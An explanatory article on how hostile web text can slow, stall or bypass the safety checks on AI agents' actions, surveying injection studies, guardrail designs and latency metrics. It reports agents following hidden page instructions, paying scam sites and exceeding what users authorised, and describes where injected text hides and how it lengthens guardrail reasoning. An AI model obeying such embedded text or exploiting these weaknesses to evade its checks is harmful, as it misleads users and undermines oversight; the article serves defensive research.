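# Web content that slows or disables AI agents' safety checks and disrupts their tasks

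## Web-reading agents and the checks on their actions

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by reading content and calling tools, such as a web browser or a command shell. Unlike a chatbot, which gives its text to a person who decides what to do with it, an agent acts on its own output by clicking, filling in forms, running commands and sending messages. Some of these actions cost money or do irreversible damage, so developers often add a guardrail, which is a program or model that judges a proposed action and allows or blocks it before the agent carries it out. The check takes time, and in many designs the guardrail reads the same web pages as the agent. Anyone who can write on those pages may therefore be able to affect how long the check takes, and sometimes whether it finishes.

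Until recently a person did most of this checking. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, used to ask its user before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of those requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. For the later article, a research vendor inserted one clearly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap is wide, although Anthropic was assessing its own product and testers working on somebody else's code have less to lose than real users. The company made the automatic check the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. When the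 check stalls, the user who might step in is someone who has usually approved the agent's requests.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a replacement water filter for a particular coffee machine, for less than €20, with delivery by Friday. The agent opens a search page and reads its text. Based on that text, the request and the record of what it has done so far, the model proposes a next step, e.g., opening the second result. The software around the model passes this proposal to the guardrail, which runs one safety check and returns a verdict, allow or block. If the verdict is "allow", the browser opens the shop's page, and the agent reads the description, the price, the delivery terms and forty customer reviews. It then proposes putting the filter in the basket. The guardrail checks this step, the browser clicks, and the agent reads the basket. The agent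 repeats this process for the address form and the payment. A purchase like this might take a dozen turns of the loop, with up to a dozen safety checks.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) formalize the loop in *From Shield to Target*, a study of attacks on guardrails. At step t the guardrail receives a context cₜ = (τₜ, aₜ), where aₜ is the proposed action and τₜ is the trajectory, which consists of the user's request, everything the agent has observed, its memory and its earlier actions. The guardrail returns rₜ = (φₜ, vₜ), a written analysis followed by a verdict, and the agent proceeds only after vₜ arrives. Uber engineers Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe the same dependence in a working product in *Persona Guardrail*. They point out that a blocking guardrail cannot run in the background, so its running time adds directly to the user's wait.

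The trajectory also grows with each step. In designs like the one Zhou and colleagues model, a stranger's review that the agent read at step four is still part of the guardrail's input when the guardrail judges the payment at step nine. Real products vary considerably in how much of the trajectory they pass on.

### Tokens and running time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often only parts of words. It can process input tokens largely in parallel, but it writes output tokens one at a time, because each depends on all those before it and requires another pass through the model. Running time therefore grows with the amount the model writes. Zhou and colleagues treat the resources used for generation as roughly proportional to the number of tokens generated.

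At 100 tokens a second, a round number for illustration, a one-token verdict takes almost no time once the model has processed its input, an analysis of 300 tokens takes three seconds, and one of 30,000 tokens takes five minutes. With a dozen checks, the user waits 36 seconds for the coffee filter if the checks take three seconds each, and six minutes if they take 30 seconds each. Processing the input also takes time, and a long page takes longer than a short one. Software can store and reuse that work, but it can't do the same for an analysis the model hasn't written yet. When Anthropic's guardrail examines the same action twice, the second pass reuses almost all of the processed input from the first.

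### Changing a decision and withholding one

Hostile text is anything an attacker writes into content an agent may read, such as a seller's description, a customer review or a part of the page that human visitors never see. Indirect prompt injection means influencing a model through such text, without access to the user's request. In the threat model of Zhou and colleagues, the attacker publishes the text and waits for an agent to read it. The attacker cannot choose the user's task, force the agent to visit a page or see the guardrail's instructions. Pal and colleagues, by contrast, built Uber's guardrail against users who type malicious requests, and did not evaluate it against indirect injection.

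Most work on prompt injection is about attacks that try to change a system's decisions. In the shop, such an attack would try to make the agent buy from a different seller or send the user's card details elsewhere, or to make the guardrail approve such a step. The attack fails if the guardrail blocks the step. An availability attack makes a system slow, expensive or unusable, whether or not its answers change. Even if every verdict is correct, the filter may sell out while the agent waits for one. Zhou and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful even when the verdict is "block", provided the guardrail used far more computation than normal. They set two security goals for a guardrail: it must block harmful actions while allowing harmless ones, and it must return its verdict within a predictable budget of time and computation, which they call bounded availability. These goals conflict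 because a longer analysis may improve the judgment but uses more of the budget.

Tests of commercial products tend to measure only the first goal. The evaluation company Trajectory Labs ran 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios ten times each for Anthropic. None of the attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the automatic check switched on, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the equivalent check in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Success meant an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as data theft, financial fraud or credential phishing. The Claude result is encouraging about decisions, but the tests did not measure availability, because an attack that left an agent stuck on a page for an hour until it gave up would have counted as a failure.

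The two kinds of attack overlap in one case. If a system allows an action when its check times out, delaying the check also causes a wrong decision.

### Fixed rules, scores and written reasoning

The guardrails that need the least computation apply fixed rules. A program extracts a few features of the action, such as the tool, the destination or a known dangerous command, and compares them with a list. OpenHands' *Security & Action Confirmation*, the documentation of an open-source coding agent, describes rule-based analyzers that need no network connection and no model. A rule could limit the coffee-filter agent to spending €20 or to a list of approved shops, but it could not tell whether the filter fits the machine, or whether a new delivery address came from the user or from a product review. Zhou and colleagues consider static rules trivial to bypass for an attacker who uses ordinary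 language. This criticism is fair for rules that look for suspicious phrases, but less so for a spending limit, which applies however persuasive the page is.

A classifier outputs a score, typically an estimate of how likely its input is to be harmful, and a threshold converts the score into a verdict. It can recognise a threat in unfamiliar wording if it has learned that category of threat. According to Zhou and colleagues, it is weak against attacks whose every step looks harmless and against risks that depend on the user's task. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, cite another group's measurements of different guard models, which took between 4 and 1,430 milliseconds per turn. Their own classifier finished in under a millisecond because it reads the internal activations of the language model it protects, which avoids running a second large model. On three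 sets of test data it reached F1 scores (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) of between 83% and 99%. Those tests covered harmful prompts and question-answer pairs, with one underlying model, so they don't show whether the classifier can judge an agent's actions, such as a purchase.

A reasoning guardrail writes out an analysis before its verdict. It can compare the proposed action with the request and with what the agent has read, to check whether the user wanted this seller at all. However, the more it writes, the longer it takes. Pal and colleagues decided that calling a medium or large reasoning model on every request would slow Uber's product too much. Their lighter design, which uses explicit lists of what a given agent is for, reached 95.9% accuracy, compared with 85.7% for a generic guardrail built on a language model. It checks users' requests and the agent's final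 answers but not the individual actions in between, where the context matters most.

Anthropic's guardrail, which the company calls a classifier although it is a full language model, first answers with a single token, "block" or "allow". It reasons in writing and decides again only if the first answer is "block".

| Stage in Anthropic's test | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
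|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then written reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

"Overeager" actions are those in which the agent went beyond what its user had authorised. The 17% is a rough figure because it is based on only 52 such actions. Still, both columns of misses show that written reasoning let more dangerous actions through, though it also cleared harmless ones that would otherwise have been blocked. The first stage is the more relevant one for availability, because it answers in a single token and hostile text cannot lengthen that answer. On Anthropic's ordinary traffic, more than nine in ten harmless actions needed only the first stage.

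### Where the check runs

Claude Code and Codex both use a separate model to check actions, but neither runs it on every action. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, then automatically allows most read-only actions and edits inside the working folder, and sends nearly everything else to the guardrail model, which is Claude Sonnet 5 by default. Each check sends part of the session's record with the pending action and adds a network round trip before the action can run. When Claude Code sends the check request itself, it removes tool results, including the text of web pages. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now do the review as part of the agent's own model requests, and the documentation does not state that tool results are removed in that case.

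Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment with limits on files and network access. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes Codex's reviewer as a second Codex agent that judges only actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. Opening a new website in the browser is one such action, so the coffee-filter errand would need a review when the agent opens the shop's site, though not necessarily at every click. The reviewer typically receives relevant tool outputs along with the user's messages, so text from a web page may reach it. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate the workload with a snapshot from inside OpenAI, in which 720 of 10,000 actions went to the reviewer and 713 of those were approved. They write that the arrangement "sacrifices speed for security" compared with running unchecked. The reviewer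 was then GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting, and OpenAI has since released a newer version.

An agent's own model can also rate the risk of its actions. In the OpenHands configuration that Zhou and colleagues tested, every tool call contained a field for security risk (low, medium or high), which the model filled in while writing the call. This saves a second request, but a page that draws the model into long deliberation delays both the action and its rating, and a model that a page has misled rates its own mistake. OpenHands warns that the model "can be manipulated". Its documentation is not quite consistent about which model does the rating. It describes risk labels that the model attaches while generating an action, but a few lines later lists the use of a separate model as a feature. Zhou and colleagues also name Claude Code's auto mode as an example of a built-in rating, but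 Anthropic describes it as using a separate model.

Some systems run several checks on one action. OpenHands can combine its rule-based analyzers with a model's rating and use the highest risk reported. The rules finish immediately, so the model determines how long the combined check takes. In the desktop agent that Zhou and colleagues built for their experiments, three guardrail checks accompanied each action, and text that lengthens one check can lengthen all three. Delegating a task also adds checks. When Claude Code hands part of a task to a helper agent, Anthropic's guardrail reviews the assignment beforehand, applies its usual sequence of steps to each of the helper's actions, and examines the finished work before the main agent reads the report.

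### What the user can lose

A user waiting for an agent to buy a coffee filter can lose out in three ways. The guardrail's verdict can be missing or wrong, so that an unchecked payment goes through or the guardrail blocks a good purchase. The purchase can be delayed, which wastes the user's time and the operator's computation. The task can also remain unfinished, with the filter in the basket and no order placed. These losses often occur together, but any of them can occur alone. A guardrail can return a wrong verdict within a second, or take ten minutes to return a correct one, after which the order goes through. An agent can also abandon the task early because of something it read on the page, even though every check on its actions ran quickly and correctly.

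## How text on a web page reaches the agent and the guardrail

When a browser opens the coffee-filter page, it receives the page's HTML source code and builds a tree of elements from it, called the Document Object Model (DOM). The tree contains the price and the reviews, but also styling rules, developers' comments and data for search engines. The browser uses this tree to draw the page that a person sees. The agent's software has to turn the tree or the drawn page into a description that fits in the model's input, and developers differ considerably in what they include.

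### From page to model input

The simplest method strips out the markup and passes on the remaining text. The result is short, but it no longer shows which words were a headline, which came from a customer and which the browser would never have displayed. Passing on the full HTML preserves many of these distinctions but uses far more tokens. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a single form field for entering a weight takes up over 100 lines of HTML.

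The same field takes up only a few lines in the accessibility tree, a description of the page that browsers generate for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users. The tree lists buttons, links and text boxes with their roles and labels, and leaves out most of the layout. OpenAI's Atlas browser uses these roles and labels to interpret pages. Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes OpenAI's advice that site owners add descriptive roles and labels.

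Most production agents combine screenshots with some form of page structure, according to the web-development site SitePoint. This may remove any safety gained from seeing only what a person sees. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a list of clickable elements accompanies the screenshot. Each element has a text description, which may come from the DOM, nearby text or text recognition. The web agent in *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark, receives the raw HTML, a screenshot and the accessibility tree.

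Giving the agent a screenshot in addition to the accessibility tree did little to protect it in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025). Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 9 of 104 runs with the accessibility tree alone and in 11 of 105 with both. With so few runs, the comparison could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

The benchmark's developers ruled out full HTML because it uses so many tokens. However, in *Read More, Think More* (2026), the more capable proprietary models completed more tasks with HTML than with the accessibility tree, while weaker open models often did worse. As models improve, developers therefore have more reason to give them the raw page, including the parts visitors don't see.

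### Text that only the model sees

Some differences between the two views are harmless. A person, or an agent that relies on screenshots, has to scroll to reach the fortieth review. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a study of how websites can recognise agents, points out that an agent that reads the DOM or the accessibility tree may receive that review as soon as the page loads.

A site's owner can also hide text on purpose. Styling rules can make it tiny, give it the colour of the background, move it off the screen or cover it with another element, but it will still be in the DOM. Comments and metadata never appear on the drawn page. Sites use one form of metadata, JSON-LD, to describe a product or organisation to search engines in a fixed format. Much of this invisible content has a legitimate purpose, so it is difficult to filter out safely before the model reads the page. For instance,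 a filter that removes every label sighted visitors can't see could also remove the name of a button the agent needs.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) is a large independent survey of such text. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses in the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and added pages from two search engines for internet-connected servers. They confirmed 15,387 embedded instructions to AI systems, of which 87% were invisible to people. About half were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends before the page. When the researchers loaded the pages in January 2026, 236 of the instructions were definitely visible and another 1,583 had disappeared.

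In their survey, Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models obey this text. They took 100 of the instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, presenting each page in four formats.

| Format given to the model | Followed the embedded instruction | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
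| Raw server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text was the riskiest format, probably because it removes the signs that an instruction was hidden and makes it look like any other sentence on the page. Small models followed 8% of the instructions in that format. The low figures for HTML and raw responses may partly reflect page length, since many of these pages were too long for some of the models to process. A page that is too long can stop a model even if the model follows none of the instructions in it. The test involved only summaries, so it does not show how often a complete agent, with its own instructions and safeguards, would follow hidden instructions.

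### Why the guardrail receives the same text

Many guardrails receive the record of what the agent has read because they need it to judge an action. For example, a guardrail may need to check whether a new delivery address came from the user or from a product review. If software has turned a page's hidden text into plain text for the agent, the guardrail receives that text too.

Zhou and colleagues argue that the guardrail is a more exposed target than the agent's own model because it runs on every action, receives third-party content in raw form, and must reason about that content at length. The argument fits the systems they model, but the first two conditions don't hold everywhere. Codex reviews only actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary, and Claude Code removes tool results from the check request when it sends that request itself. Even then, words from a page can reach the guardrail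 if the agent copies them into the action it proposes.

Google's Chrome browser separates the agent and the guardrail further. The model that plans the browser's actions reads page content, which Google acknowledges makes it inherently vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, can veto those actions, but it examines only metadata about the proposed action, according to Google Cloud. SecurityWeek quotes Google's claim that the critic therefore "cannot be poisoned directly from the web". Page content could still reach it indirectly, since the metadata may include something the page supplied, such as the address of a link. But a customer review that never reaches the critic cannot lengthen its analysis. The critic also has less evidence to work with. It can recognise that a payment fits a request to buy a filter, but it may miss that the product page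 lists a different coffee machine.

### What the attacker needs and lacks

An attacker needs a place to publish text that an agent will later read, and can get one without breaking into any system. They might own a website, list a product on a marketplace, write a review, or contribute a file to a public software project. For the attack that Zhou and colleagues study, the attacker also needs enough computing power to run their own guardrail model and prepare the text against it.

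Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot see the user's task, the guardrail's instructions, the guardrail model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or the agent's internal state. Once the text is online, the attacker can observe only rough effects, such as a slow response, a timeout, or whether the agent eventually completed the action.

Attackers can't force an agent to visit their page, but they can make a visit more likely. The security company Zscaler found a fraudulent site that an attacker had filled with search terms related to a fictitious Python package, so that an agent looking for the package, or for help with an error in it, might land there. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that the same attacker had ten code repositories on GitHub that linked to similar sites.

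The site's own operator usually writes the embedded text. Khodayari and colleagues attribute 78.4% of the instructions they found to site operators, 20.1% to people who post content such as job advertisements or marketplace listings on a platform, and 1.4% to users who leave comments. A hostile review of the coffee filter would belong to the last group, which may be larger than it appears because Common Crawl covers little of the content behind logins. A reviewer also tends to have fewer places to hide text than an operator, who controls the page's styling, metadata and headers.

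### Hostile text on the live web

Embedded instructions are rare but long-lived. Khodayari and colleagues found them on 9,676 pages in Common Crawl, or about eight pages in a million. The Internet Archive had saved some of these pages a year earlier, and two thirds of those copies already contained such text. The researchers searched for known phrases, so these are minimum figures. The figures also include much text that is not hostile, such as notices forbidding the use of personal data and tests that websites use to detect bots.

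Google also searched Common Crawl, whose monthly editions contain two to three billion pages each. It looked for known phrases, had its Gemini model classify the matches by intent, and had people review the results. Most matches in its early trials were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the phrases that attacks use. One such article, by Palo Alto Networks, opens with a notice telling AI agents not to follow the examples in it.

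Among the genuine cases, Google found pranks, requests for favourable treatment in AI summaries, attempts to keep AI systems away from a site, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. It describes the attacks as unsophisticated but expects them to become more numerous and more complex. Google sells AI products and uses the post to advertise its work on securing them, but this gives it no obvious reason to understate the attackers' skill.

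In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani, of the security company Forcepoint, analyses ten hostile texts from live sites, nine of them hidden from visitors. Two were meant to obtain money and one to delete files. Two others were meant to make the model refuse or give no answer, which attacks availability by stopping the model rather than slowing it. Sewani concludes that attackers are actively weaponising indirect prompt injection, but he documents no agent that obeyed the texts. At least one text looks more like self-promotion than crime, because its instructions are to credit a blog's author and suggest contacting him about consulting.

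Sewani also takes the reuse of wording across sites as a sign of organised tooling. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Copying would explain the repetition just as well. In the survey by Khodayari and colleagues, 54 templates accounted for 95% of all instances, including many with defensive purposes.

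Zscaler also tested whether agents would pay on the fraudulent Python site, whose hidden text and JSON-LD data presented a $3 licence fee as the solution to a software error. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox with 26 models. Four paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler chose this set-up to measure the greatest possible exposure, so the result is weak evidence of how often a commercial agent with a guardrail or a spending limit would pay.

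A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site as genuine when given it alongside other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when given it alone. No model accepted the fake when it also had the official DeBank site for comparison.

Zscaler describes these results as "measurable real-world impact", but it took the measurements in its own sandbox. The scam's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amounts the site asked for, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier attacks. The AI-written summary in OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, nevertheless mentions financial losses. The pages that Zscaler and Forcepoint found are real, but both companies sell protection against such pages and promote it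 at the end of their reports, so they benefit when readers consider the pages dangerous.

Neither these company reports nor the survey by Khodayari and colleagues describes a page written to slow a guardrail. The nearest example is a site in Google's scan that directs AI systems to a second page that never stops sending text. Google suggests the site's author may have hoped to waste resources or cause timeouts. Khodayari and colleagues found 8,469 instructions to produce junk or excessive output, mainly aimed at programs that collect web pages in bulk. One template, found on 1,018 sites, is an instruction to repeat something indefinitely. Its numbers almost match those for one type of custom HTTP header, so most copies are probably in headers, which many agents never pass to their model.

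All of these examples target the model that reads the page rather than the one that checks its actions. The surveys were also poorly suited to finding attacks on guardrails. Google, Forcepoint, and Khodayari and colleagues searched for familiar phrases, especially those telling a model to disregard its instructions, but text that prolongs a safety check need not contain them. A site could also show the hostile version of a page only to AI agents, in which case Common Crawl would have stored the harmless one.

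## How slowdown and lost work are measured

Without examples from the live web, the evidence about attacks that slow guardrails comes mainly from experiments. Their results depend heavily on what the researchers counted and what they compared it with.

### The amplification ratio

The usual measure is the amplification ratio, which is the cost under attack divided by the cost on a comparable harmless input. If a guardrail writes 300 tokens about an ordinary product page and 9,000 about the same page with a hostile review on it, the ratio is 30. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey that covers systems from driverless cars to language models, define it as

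AF = M(x_adv) / median of M(x₀) over all x₀ in B(x_adv)

Here M is the measured quantity, x_adv is the attacked input, and B(x_adv) is a set of harmless inputs that resemble it. If the attacker altered an existing page, the original page's M replaces the median. Researchers should choose the harmless set in advance, match it to the attacked input by task type and length, and run it on the same model, settings and hardware. They must not choose harmless pages based on the length of the attacked output, because the attack would then influence its own baseline.

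Hostile text makes a page longer, so a slowdown ratio measured against a shorter harmless page mixes the effect of the hostile content with the effect of the added length. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) found that models that reason in writing can write less when the input is longer. When passages from Shakespeare's plays were placed before maths problems, the average reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B fell from 8,003 tokens to 3,762. Suppose a long hostile page made that model write 37,620 tokens. The ratio would be 4.7 against the short harmless input and 10 against the long one. A small Olmo 3 model without reasoning training wrote more with the added passages, 1,162 tokens instead of 925. Maths problems are not safety checks, but these results show that researchers can't correct for length by guessing whether it raises or lowers the token count.

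Zhou and colleagues used harmless inputs of matching length, but their baseline is not always clear. In a comparison of attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they list 61,981 characters of reasoning under their own attack and 1,984 on the harmless input. That is a ratio of 31.2, but they print 27.7, probably from another experiment with a different baseline. The discrepancy is small, and readers can notice it only because the paper also gives the absolute numbers.

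### Characters, tokens, seconds and money

Absolute numbers also matter when two ratios look alike. Zhou and colleagues tested guardrails on ASB, a benchmark of agent tasks with risks such as privacy breaches and financial harm. The table shows three of their results. The harmless baseline is calculated from the other two columns.

| Guardrail model | Characters under attack | Ratio | Characters on harmless input (approx.) |
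|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 521,697 | 26.3× | 19,800 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17,857 | 21.8× | 820 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77,176 | 63.4× | 1,200 |

Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-4o-mini have similar ratios, but Qwen wrote 29 times as much text under attack as GPT-4o-mini did. Qwen's ratio is low because it also wrote a lot in response to harmless inputs. DeepSeek has by far the highest ratio but wrote less than a sixth as much as Qwen. An operator estimating how long users will wait, or how many servers to rent, needs the amount of text written under attack (second column) more than the ratio (third column).

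These are counts of characters, although the paper's abstract calls the resulting range of 13× to 63× "token amplification", and Gu and colleagues repeat it as a token figure. The character ratio equals the token ratio only if tokens have the same average length in both outputs. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so the same number of characters can mean different amounts of work for different models.

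Token counts are an imperfect guide to delay. In a test with a web shop, Zhou and colleagues measured 39.3 times as many tokens under attack but only 27.6 times the delay. Part of a check's running time, such as the network connection, does not grow with the output, which lowers the delay ratio, while a busy server can raise it. The two figures also use different units, since the delay is per step and the tokens are per task, although the text describes both as per step. If the attacked tasks took more steps, that would also have raised their token count. The paper similarly confuses task and step in its figure of 131× for one checkout task. This figure refers to 1,310.8 seconds over 15 steps, or about 87 seconds per step, but the paper illustrates it with a single check that takes 21 minutes.

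Comparing costs gives yet another ratio, because providers usually charge less for input tokens than for output tokens. At $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, a check that reads 10,000 tokens and writes 300 costs 1.15 cents. If hostile text makes it write 30,000, its output grows 100-fold, but its cost rises only about 14-fold, to 16 cents.

The attacker's costs also matter. Gu and colleagues separate the one-time cost of preparing an attack from the cost of each delivery, and they want failed attempts included. A hostile web page costs almost nothing to deliver, since the attacker pays nothing extra when another agent visits.

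### Averages, peaks and cut-offs

The largest delay in Zhou and colleagues' abstract, 148-fold, is a peak from a single check that took 730.8 seconds in a test where several agents exchanged messages. The average for hostile text in those messages was 8.0×. The peak shows what can happen, but it tends to rise with the number of attempts, so a study that runs more tests will usually report a higher one.

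Averages can mislead too. If 98 checks take one second and two take 700 seconds, the mean is 15 seconds, though no check took close to that long. Gu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting P50, P95 and P99, the times within which 50%, 95% and 99% of requests finish. In this example P50 and P95 are one second and P99 is 700. The slow end of the distribution is called tail latency. An agent that needs a dozen checks per purchase is more likely to hit a slow one than an agent that needs only one. Timing the same page a hundred times doesn't help much, because it measures variation in the server and gives little information about other pages.

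Researchers can also average slowdowns in two ways, by taking the mean of each check's ratio or the ratio of the average times. Suppose hostile text lengthens one check from 1 second to 50 and another from 10 seconds to 20. The mean of the ratios is 26, but the ratio of the average times is about 6.4. The 27.6× figure from the web shop is a ratio of average times.

Output caps limit how much slowdown a study can measure. The highest token ratio in the multi-agent test was 115.8×, from a check that reached the cap after more than 82,000 tokens. This implies a baseline of about 700 tokens for harmless content, so a cap of 7,000 would have limited the ratio for the same text to at most 10×. Gu and colleagues point out that, for attacks that reach the cap, the ratio depends as much on the system's settings as on the attack.

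Timeouts can similarly lower the average delay in seconds. A check that would have run for 12 minutes counts as 30 seconds if the system stops it there, so the number of timeouts needs to be reported with the average. In the web shop, Zhou and colleagues recorded 34 timeouts in the condition where a check that exceeded 30 seconds blocked the action. The average delay per step was 57.51 seconds, longer than a single check could take if stopped at the limit. The delay may include repeated attempts, or the clock may have kept running after the cut-off. They also list five timeouts in the condition that had no timeout set, presumably caused by another limit in the software.

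### Lost tasks and false alarms

None of these measures shows whether the user got the coffee filter. To measure that, many studies use the definitions in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which agents handle email, banking, travel bookings and workplace chat. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of test cases, each pairing a user task with an attacker's goal, in which the agent completes the user's task "without any adversarial side effects". Targeted attack success is the share of these cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. A program checks the agent's answer and the final state of the simulated accounts, so the results don't depend on a language model that the hostile text might also influence.

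Debenedetti and colleagues interpret utility under attack as a form of robustness to denial of service. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) notes that this measure is only meaningful when compared with the same model's benign utility. In the original tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 78% benign utility to 51% under attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed at about 34%, with no measurable loss, but was still less useful under attack than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

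The two shares must also cover the same mix of tasks. AgentDojo's first version has 97 user tasks and 629 test cases. Banking accounts for 16% of the tasks but 23% of the cases, because each banking task is paired with more attacker goals. If banking tasks are easier than average, utility under attack will look better than it should. *Render Before Reading* (2026) avoids this by running the same pairs of tasks and attacker goals with the hostile text removed, so some tasks run several times. Version 1.2.1 of AgentDojo has 949 cases, more than half of them in the email and calendar suite, so its totals are hard to compare with those from 2024.

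Utility can fall for reasons other than disruption. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found AgentDojo cases in which the hostile text replaced information the agent needed, such as the contents of a bill it had to pay. No agent could have completed that task, even by ignoring the attacker. Studies also define utility differently. *SecOPD* (2026) counts every completed user task, even if the agent also did what the attacker wanted. An agent that buys the filter but also sends the card details to a stranger would therefore count as successful, which it would not under AgentDojo's original definition. The looser rule is better for measuring lost work if the study reports attack success separately.

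Utility under attack also doesn't measure how long a task takes. Unless the test has a time limit, an order placed after three hours counts the same as one placed after three minutes. In the web shop of Zhou and colleagues, the agent completed five of ten tasks normally and four of ten under attack without a 30-second timeout, although each step under attack took 27.6 times as long. The difference of one task could easily be due to chance. Goodput, the number of useful requests completed per unit of time, would have captured the slowdown.

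A guardrail can itself cause lost work when false alarms block harmless actions. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested PIGuard, a program that detects prompt injection, with an agent running on DeepSeek-v4-Pro. PIGuard reduced the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from under 10% to zero, but the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. A guardrail can stop most attacks with little lost work. With one guardrail in *CT0* (2026), successful attacks fell from 16 of 64 to 2, and completed harmless tasks fell only from 23 of 32 to 22. With another, successful attacks fell to 4, but completed tasks fell to 13.

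A single combined score can hide lost work. *Kairos* (2026) multiplies benign utility by the share of attacks that fail, which leaves out utility under attack. On one of its benchmarks, a defence called Progent tied for the highest score while completing only 5.8% of tasks under attack. In an availability study, task success is informative only if researchers measure it with and without the guardrail, and with and without hostile text.

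### When a costlier check becomes a failure

A guardrail that takes 30 times as long to run may cause a purchase to fail or barely delay it. Gu and colleagues identify six conditions that determine the outcome, and most depend on the system around the model.

The first is the guardrail's share of the critical path, the chain of steps that determines the total running time. If the guardrail normally takes a fraction f of that time and an attack multiplies its running time by A, the whole task takes

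A_total = 1 + f(A − 1)

times as long, assuming that the steps run one after another and nothing else changes. Suppose that buying the filter normally takes two minutes, of which the checks take 12 seconds, so f = 0.1. A 27.6-fold slowdown of every check makes the purchase 3.7 times as long, a little over seven minutes. If the checks normally take half of the two minutes, the same slowdown extends the purchase to almost half an hour. Only checks whose input contains the hostile text belong in f. Gu and colleagues cite an attack on a driverless car's cameras that slowed one stage 454-fold and the whole pipeline 28-fold.

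Slack, the time to spare before a deadline, is the second condition. With a normal duration T and a deadline D, the task is late only if

A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f

If the shop holds the basket for ten minutes, the checks must slow down more than 41-fold for the basket to expire in the first version of the example, but only 9-fold in the second. An output cap may prevent the larger slowdown.

Existing caps and timeouts can also change the kind of failure. In the first version, each check normally takes one second, so a 30-second timeout limits the slowdown to 30-fold. The order can still go through in time, but some or all of the checks will end without a verdict. The study then has to count missing verdicts, because the delay alone would look acceptable.

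The fourth condition is accumulation. In the web shop test, the guardrail checked each action separately and had no memory, so the hostile text affected the guardrail only while the text was on the current page. If a guardrail receives the whole trajectory, the slowdown can last for the rest of the task. Unfinished checks can also pile up in a queue, so Gu and colleagues recommend measuring the backlog and the time a system needs to recover after the attack ends.

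If several agents share a guardrail, the users most affected may be those who never opened the page. Their waiting time is measured separately, and Zhou and colleagues reported waits of 113 to 146 seconds in one test.

The last condition is the fallback rule, which allows or blocks the action when the safety check's verdict is late. A system that allows the action would score higher on task success, even if a payment went through unchecked.

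### What a study should report

According to Gu and colleagues, most studies report how much an attack slows a component, but few report the figures needed to work out its effect on the whole system. For a guardrail, the minimum would be:

- tokens and seconds per check, with and without the hostile text, as absolute numbers and as a ratio, together with the model, its settings and the hardware
- how the researchers chose the harmless inputs and matched their length
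- the number of separate pages and tasks tested, with the median, P95, P99 and maximum
- the output cap, the timeout and the fallback rule, and how many checks reached either limit
- the guardrail's normal share of the task's running time, and the deadline if there is one
- the share of tasks completed in time, with and without hostile text and with and without the guardrail
- the share of harmless actions blocked, and the number of actions carried out without a verdict
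- the delay to other users of the same guardrail, and how long it lasts after the attack ends
- what the attacker could see and control, and what the attack cost to prepare and deliver

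## How hostile pages slow the agent's own reasoning and tool use

Earlier research on slowdowns focuses on the agent's own model, which reads a hostile page before any guardrail does. Researchers have found that text in a source can make the model reason for longer before it answers, and that a tool's responses can lead the agent to make more calls than the task needs. Both methods have much less effect on guardrails, but they can multiply the agent's running time and costs.

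### Inputs that cost more than their size suggests

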